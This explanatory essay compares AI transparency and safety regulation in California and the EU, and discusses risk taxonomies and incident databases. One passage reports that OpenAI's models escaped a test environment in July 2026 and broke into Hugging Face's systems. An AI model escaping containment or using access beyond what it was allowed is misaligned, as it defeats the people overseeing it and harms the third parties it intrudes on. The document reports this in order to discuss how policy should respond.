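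SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or to demand the evidence behind a company's summary. In July 2025, legislators amended the bill to make developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed this requirement before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers now only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

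Employees are the law's main independent check. If staff who work on the risk of critical incidents tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An employee may know that the company skipped a test its framework required, while someone reading the published documents would be unlikely to discover this.

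Pressure for stronger checks grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

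In September, Newsom signed one law that lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom also asked officials whether independent organisations should verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether they should work inside the companies' laboratories.

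The officials responded on 18 November, recommending that the state set minimum standards itself and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker had already signed a law on 6 July that requires independent third-party audits. No other American jurisdiction had such a requirement at the time, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

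Federal proposals could strengthen or replace these state rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws it considers burdensome. In June, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, an executive order invited companies to let the government examine models before release. CSIS notes that the White House had considered a mandatory review but chose a voluntary one. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

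### One threshold for engineers and lawyers

Engineers and lawyers use the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, for the legal category "frontier model", but they associate different information with it. The museum's maps similarly shared an outline of California but showed different things inside it.

For an engineer, this is a quantity she can estimate from the design of a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

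6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A lawyer who uses the engineer's estimate to work out the model's legal duties will give different advice in California and the European Union. The model used roughly a third of the computing power that would bring it under California's SB 53. But it used well over 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the point at which the EU's heaviest duties for AI models normally begin.

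The lawyer and the engineers have to keep talking after the first training run. SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model can cross the threshold after the lawyer has checked it. A company can also become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, if it intends to use enough computing power, so the lawyer needs to know what the engineers plan to train.

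Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a model is above a threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It placed about 15 others between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but such a list depends on what outsiders can estimate. GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of the three models, yet when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, the company said it had complied and did not argue that its model was too small to be covered.

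Computing power is a useful threshold for legislators because developers can predict it before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The threshold becomes less useful as engineers find ways to build more capable models with less computing. Many people noticed this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model with a reported training cost of only $6 million, though the full development cost seems to have been much higher. A draft of New York's frontier AI law also covered cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks DeepSeek probably prompted this provision, which legislators later removed.

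Newsom had raised the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same basic threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged in the new law that smaller developers might require further legislation.

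When a model below the threshold matches the abilities of one above it, an engineer may consider them equally risky, but a lawyer will still find legal duties for only one. Someone then has to change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU is more flexible, since its regulator can impose the heaviest duties on individual models below 10²⁵ operations. That makes it easier to respond to a model like R1 but harder for developers to know in advance which rules will apply.

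SB 53's revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with a lot of investment but few customers could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still have to publish only the basic part of the transparency report, because its revenue is below $500 million.

### Three groups of readers in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. CSIS puts the start of the basic level at 10²³ operations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", usually those above 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

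The Act describes these duties broadly, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

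The EU's main documents reach different readers:

| Document | AI Office (the EU regulator) | Companies that build on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | All fields, on request | The fields they need to use the model properly | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training data | The published version | The published version | A summary that follows an official template |
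| Safety and Security Model Report | The full report, normally by the time of release | No separate version | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The Model Documentation Form is the closest modern equivalent of Grinnell's collecting form. Every developer that uses it answers the same questions about a model's structure, size, training data, intended uses, licence, computing power and energy use. The form marks who should receive each answer. If the newspaper from the earlier example built a moderation tool on a general-purpose model, its engineer should receive information about the model's suitable uses and the technical requirements for connecting it to other software. The figures for computing power and energy go only to regulators, so the public doesn't automatically see the computing power figure, which largely determines which duties apply to a model.

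The public summary of training data is useful to a narrower group. Its template asks developers to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of material they collected from each, or fewer for small companies. A publisher can search the list for its own website but can't tell which of its articles the developer used.

The Safety and Security Model Report is similar to a system card, but it is confidential, and the developer must explain in it why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop being valid. Mowshowitz wanted something similar from Anthropic when he asked which test result would have crossed its biology threshold. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a reader can examine some of the evidence directly. The AI Office receives these details, but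 a blogger would have to rely on the public summary.

The report also describes how the developer intends the model to behave, so an official can tell whether the model behaved as intended. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) page mentions this requirement in its list of related research. The Code also normally requires an outside evaluation. CSIS says a company can skip this if the model is similar to another that is already considered safe, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. AI companies objected that the evaluation requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead work on the Code, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

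### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now do much more than California's Office of Emergency Services. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

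The two amounts are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For one with €20 billion, the maximum rises to €600 million. California's $1 million limit applies to each violation, so penalties could add up, but the limit does not rise with company size.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

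The office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These companies could be especially helpful, because one that relies on a model every day may discover errors in its documentation long before an official does.

Staffing may limit what the office can do with its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to assess models from companies with far more engineers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively. The break-in happened before those powers took effect, so it isn't a fair test of how the office uses them.

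An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has delayed the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. The delay did not stop enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models. National regulators have been slow to organise. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market supervision, though the deadline was the previous August. This matters less for general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly.

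### Publishing documents or filing them in confidence

California and the EU both combine public documents with confidential ones, but they keep different things private. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Their confidential filings mainly cover incidents and the risks of internal use. In the EU, the full risk report is confidential.

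Publication lets anyone read a document without permission, including people a regulator would not think to ask. Jonathon Ready noticed the hidden restriction in the card for Claude Fable 5, and the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its report. But company lawyers know that critics, competitors and opponents in court will also read the text, which gives them another reason to keep it vague.

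A confidential report can include things that would be dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed weakness in a model's safeguards or a detailed biology test. A company may also be more willing to describe a failed experiment in one. But everyone else then depends on the few officials who read the report. Outside experts cannot point out a weak test that the officials overlook, and the public may never learn of a problem that the officials understand but are reluctant to confront an important company about.

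The public may see little of what large developers tell California about their internal use of models. By default, these developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months, which the law exempts from requests under the state's public records act. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but it has no similar duty for the internal-use summaries. Yet outsiders know least about internal use, and OpenAI has used at least one model widely internally before outside testing finished.

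An AI Office official who has read a full Model Report can tell whether its public summary leaves out an awkward result, and a company that knows this may write a fairer summary. California has a weaker check. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text but not to send it to anyone, so it is likely to matter only if a dispute has already started.

### What a fixed template can improve

SB 53 was meant to produce "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it mostly standardised the list of subjects to report on. The easiest items to compare, such as a model's release date and supported languages, are also the least informative. In the section on catastrophic risk, one company might summarise a biology quiz and another an experiment with human volunteers. Both could comply, but a reader could not tell from these summaries which model was more dangerous.

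The EU's form goes further, because developers use it to report how they measured computing power and energy use as well as the figures themselves. An official can then see whether two companies counted the same things.

Critics of templates worry that companies will concentrate on filling in every box. The automated text in Hugging Face's environmental sections and the "N/A" answers in Google's Data Cards are some evidence for this. A legal penalty should reduce blank or false entries, but it does little to prevent answers that are accurate yet unhelpful.

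A fixed form can also miss new problems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face break-in supports his concern about detailed rules, since it fell outside a definition the legislature had written less than a year earlier. But it also shows that a transparency law can leave the state uninformed about a serious incident.

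Templates work best for definite facts, such as a model's size, its licence or the amount of computing power used to train it. Judging whether a risk is acceptable takes an argument, and a box labelled "acceptable: yes" would hide the reasoning that an expert ought to challenge. The EU roughly follows this division, using the Model Documentation Form for facts and the Model Report for arguments.

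Fixed fields also let software do some of the checking. In *Compliance Cards* (2024), Marino and colleagues proposed machine-readable cards for datasets, models and complete AI systems. Each developer enters information about its own part, and a program combines the cards to predict whether the finished system complies with the AI Act. This could help a company whose product contains components from several suppliers, because the prediction for the whole system would reflect a change to any one card.

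A program of this kind could have caught the impossible dates in the Dutch institute's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have been less useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI could have entered "no" in a field for long-range autonomy and the program would have accepted that answer, which the Midas Project disputed.

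## Risk taxonomies: shared lists of what can go wrong

A developer can comply with SB 53 without reporting whether its chatbot encourages users to harm themselves. The law covers only catastrophic risks, and one person's death falls far below its threshold. Anyone who writes a law, designs a test or fills in a report has to decide which harms to include. They often start from a risk taxonomy, a classification of the harms AI may cause.

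Dozens of taxonomies exist, and the same word can mean different things in different ones. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or it can mean freedom from government surveillance. An engineer who promises to protect privacy and a regulator who demands it may have different problems in mind.

### A list made from other lists

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to bring these taxonomies together in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, copied the risks from existing taxonomies into one public database. The database held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). By March 2026, when the journal *Patterns* published the team's paper, it held 1,725 from 74 documents.

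The team began in April 2024 by searching an index of academic literature and seven preprint servers. These searches, along with followed-up references and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met other conditions, which left 9,343 records unread.

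This method nearly missed one of four papers that the team already considered essential, because the software had placed it several thousand places down the queue. The researchers switched to a different model, which placed it within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

Five researchers then copied the risks into the database, keeping the original wording where they could. They noticed that some taxonomies explained why harms happen and others described the harms themselves, so they classified each risk in two ways:

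- **By cause:** whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after people start using the system. Each question also has an "other" option.
- **By domain:** one of seven areas of harm, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which divide into 24 subdomains.

For example, if someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the cause is a human acting intentionally after the model's release. This combination is the most common, covering 18% of the risks.

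The team adapted both classifications from earlier ones. They tried to fit a sample of risks into an existing taxonomy, changed its categories where the risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. The domains started as a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had no good place for attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, or an AI pursuing its own goals, so the team added categories for these.

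Only one person coded each risk, although coders could discuss difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding every risk twice would have reduced errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Two people scored every answer for the transparency index, which reports how often they agreed. Reliability matters for the repository because it is supposed to provide a common vocabulary, which will not help two compliance teams much if they would file the same risk under different headings.

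The repository is more convincing as evidence that most lists are incomplete. The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of documents, risks from interactions between AI systems in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. These percentages measure how many documents mention each risk. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so an engineer can use it as a checklist but not to decide what to fix first.

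### One harm on four lists

Other organisations have written shorter lists for particular purposes. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a profile for generative AI, which describes 12 risks and suggests actions organisations can take to manage them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, uses 12 categories of hazard in its AILuminate benchmark. The benchmark tests a system with prompts designed to produce dangerous or undesirable answers and grades it from "poor" to "excellent" (Ghosh et al., *AILuminate*, 2025).

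The EU's Code of Practice has the shortest list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types they must consider, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

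Suppose a lonely man talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for months, and it eventually encourages him to harm himself. The four lists lead to different responses:

| List | Main purpose | Where this harm belongs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Comparing taxonomies | "Exposure to toxic content" or "overreliance and unsafe use" | Nothing directly |
| NIST profile | Managing risks | "Dangerous, violent, or hateful content", and partly "human-AI configuration" | Voluntary actions |
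| AILuminate | Automated testing | "Suicide and self-harm" | Test prompts and a grade |
| EU Code of Practice | Legal duties | None of the four named risks fits well, but it could be a risk to public health | A full risk assessment, if the developer considers the risk systemic |

Someone coding this case for the MIT repository would have to choose the single most relevant subdomain. If they chose "Toxic content", an engineer would focus on what the chatbot wrote and might respond with a better filter. If they chose "Overreliance", the engineer would focus on how much the man had come to trust the chatbot, and might try to detect growing dependence or bring in a human. The repository's own example of overreliance is a user in a mental health crisis who asks an AI for psychotherapy.

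NIST's categories split the case in a similar way. NIST lists recommendations to self-harm under dangerous content, and "emotional entanglement" with a chatbot under human-AI configuration. It also suggests one possible grouping of its 12 risks, in which dangerous recommendations count as a technical malfunction and human-AI configuration counts as misuse by humans. A company that used this grouping could record the man's conversations as a failure of its product or as his misuse of it, which would affect who seems responsible. NIST notes, however, that some risks belong to more than one group.

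AILuminate is the only one of the four with a separate category for this harm, but it tests a system's response to a single prompt, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, points out that long conversations can weaken a model's safety training. A chatbot could therefore earn a good grade and still fail the man after several months.

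The essay argues that risk managers should start with a harm and trace everything that contributed to it, but that they too often start with a hazard in one component, usually the model, and work out what harm it could cause. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, officials built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. In the lonely man's case, an investigator using this approach would examine the product's design and the help available to him, as well as the chatbot's last message.

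The EU's list could have the most serious consequences, but only if the developer decides that the harm qualifies. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four named risks, but the Code defines it mainly as influence over large populations or important decision-makers. The developer would have to identify self-harm separately, as a systemic risk to public health. It would then have to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. If the risk was unacceptable, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model.

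A developer has a reasonable argument for leaving self-harm out. The experts who led the drafting of these rules stress that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older chatbots can also encourage self-harm. But developers must take serious incidents into account when they compile their lists, so reports of such cases would make the omission harder to defend.

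### What companies prohibit and governments regulate

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares the risks that companies and governments had written into their own rules. The researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They went line by line and did not use language models, which might have invented something. They grouped the risks into four levels, with four general categories at the top, 16 and then 45 narrower ones below, and 314 specific risks at the bottom.

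At the 45-category level, EU and Chinese rules each covered 23 categories and US rules covered 20. The policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70%. The researchers concluded that governments might be able to require more without creating extra work for some companies. They gave self-harm as an example of a risk that company policies named but government rules often did not.

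But the company policies in this comparison mainly restrict customers, whereas a law can impose duties on the company itself. A policy that forbids users to promote self-harm does not commit the company to testing whether its chatbot promotes self-harm. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* also warns that a policy's wide coverage of risks doesn't measure the company's efforts to reduce them. The researchers left out the frameworks in which companies describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, so the comparison provides little information about catastrophic risks.

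Some of the largest gaps were in the companies' policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned against using AI to worsen job quality or monitor workers excessively, but none of the policies covered harm to workers. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity.

Even when all the companies used the same heading, they often meant different things by it. Every company prohibited harassment, which the researchers divided into 11 types, including bullying, threats and publishing someone's private details. The most thorough policies covered only six.

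A longer list is not necessarily better. DeepSeek covered the most categories, partly because it operated in China as well as the West. Some of its rules concerned "subverting state power" and similar offences. The Chinese government tries to make companies prevent these offences, and the researchers describe those efforts as censorship.

The total of 314 also partly reflects how the researchers counted. They combined each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 risks, and each form of discrimination with each of 20 personal characteristics, which produced another 60. These 132 combinations make up 42% of the total, but they weren't each discovered separately. Listing them could still help someone writing tests, since a model may treat people fairly by age but not by religion.

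The comparison of governments also contains a mistake. The researchers report that the EU, the United States and China had seven categories in common, but they name ten. Readers can notice this because the paper lists the categories as well as the total. The comparison is also dated, since the EU's Code did not yet exist in mid-2024 and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### The choices behind the categories

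Star later studied classifications with Geoffrey Bowker in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They argued that every category makes some points of view more visible and others less. This is unavoidable, and people need categories to work together. But once an organisation builds a classification into its forms and software, the people who use it tend to forget that somebody chose the categories and could have chosen others.

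One of their cases was a classification of nursing work. Hospital records covered doctors' work in detail but included little about nurses, so a group of nursing researchers listed the tasks nurses performed, including using humour to help patients. The list made nursing work easier to study and its value easier to show. It also gave managers more detailed information for monitoring nurses, and some of what a good nurse does still depended too much on the situation to fit under a heading.

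The MIT repository also has entries that its team could not classify, 245 of 1,725 by cause and 219 by domain. Some of these were too vague, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and others were not really risks. About a fifth of the risks that the team classified by cause went under "other" because the source was unclear or because the risk arose from people and AI interacting. The lonely man's case could easily end up under "other" with risks whose authors had not explained them.

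Other omissions happened before coding began. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad taxonomies and had limited resources, so they excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered only one type of risk. Even a good, detailed taxonomy of how chatbots affect people in distress would not have qualified.

The NIST profile and the EU Code treat uncertain risks in opposite ways. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems and focused on risks for which there is already evidence. The EU's drafters invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a risk, and made loss of control one of the four risks that developers must always assess. A compliance officer who used only NIST's list might never discuss loss of control, and might not realise that NIST had excluded such risks deliberately.

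### Whether lists change what people test

Engineers have turned some taxonomies directly into tests and filters. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) contains 5,694 test prompts based on the 314 categories from the policy comparison. They let engineers check models against concerns from laws and company rules, not only those that other researchers had thought of.

In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 2, a model to detect unsafe messages to and from chatbots. Meta based the model's categories on an early MLCommons taxonomy of 13 hazards, including self-harm. The model covered 11 of them. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging those requires up-to-date facts that the model didn't have, but added both to the next version.

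China provides the clearest example of a government risk list that determines what companies test. A 2024 standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, and companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the risk categories in the related regulation. Neither company's policies explicitly covered the use of AI in sensitive services such as psychological counselling, which the regulation covered. Instead, their terms made users responsible for the risks of using the service.

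The effect of the EU's list is harder to isolate, because leading companies already tested for weapons and cyberattacks before the Code existed. Manipulation is a more useful case. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its safety framework in April 2025, three months before the EU published the Code. Google signed the Code that summer, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The timing suggests the list may have influenced this decision, but Google DeepMind said the change built on its own earlier research.

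There is less to report about the MIT repository's influence. Slattery and colleagues only propose that developers use it as a checklist and regulators as a source of specific examples. But its categories have helped other researchers. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the MIT team applied them to more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents from the AGORA collection. A legislator's aide can now look up which risks existing rules address, which would have been very laborious before. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses the categories to sort reports of real incidents.

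All these examples concern what people tested, filtered or looked up, and they don't establish that fewer people came to harm. A test can also cover the right category of harm but miss how that harm develops, as AILuminate does by testing with single prompts.

### Whose safety?

The word "safety" has an even looser meaning than the headings in these taxonomies. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argues that it works as a boundary object, because different communities can use it to cooperate without agreeing on a definition. His main example is the contrast between two American documents.

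The first principle of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, "Safe and Effective Systems", concerns harms from AI in ordinary use, including discrimination. The remedies include independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang traces this concern to early researchers such as Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

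A system could be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. A hiring program that routinely rejected qualified women would violate the Blueprint's principle, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. Conversely, a model that treated everyone fairly might still help someone attack a power grid.

The vagueness can be useful when people need allies. Biden's executive order used the word "safe" for measures on civil rights, jobs, biological weapons and foreign developers. A civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher could both support it without deciding whose problem was more urgent. The order also gave the agreement practical content by assigning federal agencies 150 specific tasks. These tasks are close to the working arrangement that Star thought a boundary object needed in addition to flexibility.

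Wang is more worried that the shared word "safety" can hide a policy's motives and risks. He argues that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are mostly about competition between the two countries, but that officials can also present them as AI safety because they limit who can build powerful models. If the restrictions increase tension, they might add as much danger as they remove. People are less likely to discuss that trade-off once everyone agrees that the policy is about safety.

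Wang also cites a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave during the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, where discussion centred on threats to humanity as a whole. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. For Wang, this raises the question of whose safety people mean. Human extinction would threaten her too, but working to prevent it does not help her with the abuse she faces now, and a government with limited staff has to decide which problem to work on.

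The dispute becomes hard to avoid when somebody has to define "safety". California eventually wrote separate laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, while SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks later in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Supporters of each law could get specific duties without first agreeing on which danger mattered more. This seems better than one vague safety law, which a company could satisfy by choosing the cheaper meaning. But separate laws work less well for problems that fall between them, such as a general-purpose chatbot whose operator argues that it isn't a companion.

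Researchers are similarly divided. People in "AI ethics" have mostly studied injustice and harms that are already happening, while people in "AI safety" have mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the two groups deal with each other. The groups can attack each other, ignore each other, work side by side without addressing their differences, or look for common ground while being open about their disagreements.

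Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last approach and suggest starting with shared problems instead of trying to reconcile the two groups' values. To find these problems, they compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. The comparison used only titles and abstracts, and it sorted papers largely by where they appeared or which organisation produced them. It can show which topics interest both fields, but not whether their members could work together on them.

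A chatbot that encourages self-harm would be a good case for ethics and safety researchers to study together. Ethics researchers have reason to study which users are most vulnerable and what help they need, and safety researchers have reason to study why a model's training fails in long conversations. Both groups could run the same simulated conversations, each equivalent to several months of use, and record when the chatbot first gave dangerous encouragement. They could then notice if their results contradicted each other, even if they disagreed about what "safety" means.

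## Incident databases: shared records of what did go wrong

An incident database collects reports of harms that have happened, along with some near misses, whereas a risk taxonomy can include harms that have never happened. An engineer designing a chatbot for people in distress can look up what went wrong with earlier chatbots. A regulator can use the same entries to see which companies built those chatbots and which deployed them.

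The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) explains that he modelled it on two older records. Aviation investigators keep a searchable archive of past accidents, and security researchers number each publicly known software flaw so that everyone refers to it the same way. AI companies had nothing similar, and he thought they were repeating each other's mistakes as a result.

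One of his examples is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" would turn up a case in which software mistranslated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was arrested. The officer couldn't prevent every such error, but she could make sure that the site clearly labelled its translations as machine-generated.

### From a news story to a numbered entry

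Anyone can submit a public document to the database. Most are news articles, but some are court filings or regulators' notices. Editors treat each document as a report, and then decide which incident it belongs to. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five tests for an incident:

- Something specific happened, rather than a general trend or risk.
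- The source identifies an AI system, even if it doesn't name the exact model.
- The harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system.
- Someone or something suffered harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or nearly did.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record an incident if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A weakness that has not yet hurt anyone goes into the database as an "issue".

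Atherton and McGregor illustrate several of their rules with an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, there would have been no incident, but the firm filed the motion with a court. The editor uses the filing date, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in four fields. Under the guide's rules they would look roughly like this:

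| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer of the AI system | Blank, unless a source identifies who made the tool |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms |
| Harmed parties | The parties to the case; the bankruptcy court |
| Implicated systems | AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

If a second newspaper covers the motion or the judge penalises the firm, the editor adds this to the existing entry, because the underlying event is the same. Another firm's defective motion would be a separate event, but it could count as a "variant" of the first if the same tool had failed in a similar way and caused similar harm.

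A regulator who reads this entry gets the name of a responsible firm and links to the evidence. An engineer learns that false material reached a court, but not which model produced it, what the lawyers had asked for, or how the errors got past the firm's checks. The editors can't guess the missing details, and Atherton and McGregor warn them not to infer a developer from a law firm's list of clients. The regulator also can't tell whether one company's tool is behind many defective filings.

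### What the editors can't settle

The database began at Partnership on AI, whose board is split between companies and civil society organisations. Its members often disagreed. They once considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but couldn't because some doubted that anyone should improve computer vision for use on people. McGregor therefore gave each incident a number and left the analysis to others. At first the incidents had no titles, partly because he expected the members to struggle to agree on them.

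Editors now write the titles and fill in the basic fields, but outside groups can still add their own categories, which makes the database a repository in Star and Griesemer's sense. Two sets are especially prominent. One, from CSET, describes the harm, such as injury, financial loss or a violation of human rights. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault may have caused the problem.

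Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database had detailed descriptions of the harm for 214 of its more than 750 incidents and technical diagnoses for 188.

They also describe cases that don't fit the format. In one, Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Editors can't establish exactly when the algorithm became part of the process or say when the harm ended. They also have to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

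People who apply the CSET categories to the same incident sometimes disagree. The researchers reduced the disagreement by repeatedly revising their definitions and examples, but some remained, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms are particularly difficult to classify. If a recommendation system shows false claims about an election to people who already distrust elections, an editor may not be able to tell whether it harmed anyone or only might have.

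Annotators record uncertainty more openly in the technical categories. They mark each cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage it came from and explain their choice, so another expert can revise it later. But these categories are of little use for a deepfake scam, because the software may have worked exactly as its makers intended.

Paeth and colleagues warn that compulsory reporting would not remove all of this uncertainty. A company may not have kept the relevant logs, or someone may have destroyed them. Saying that AI caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without the AI, and sometimes nobody can determine that.

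### Why more entries don't mean more harm

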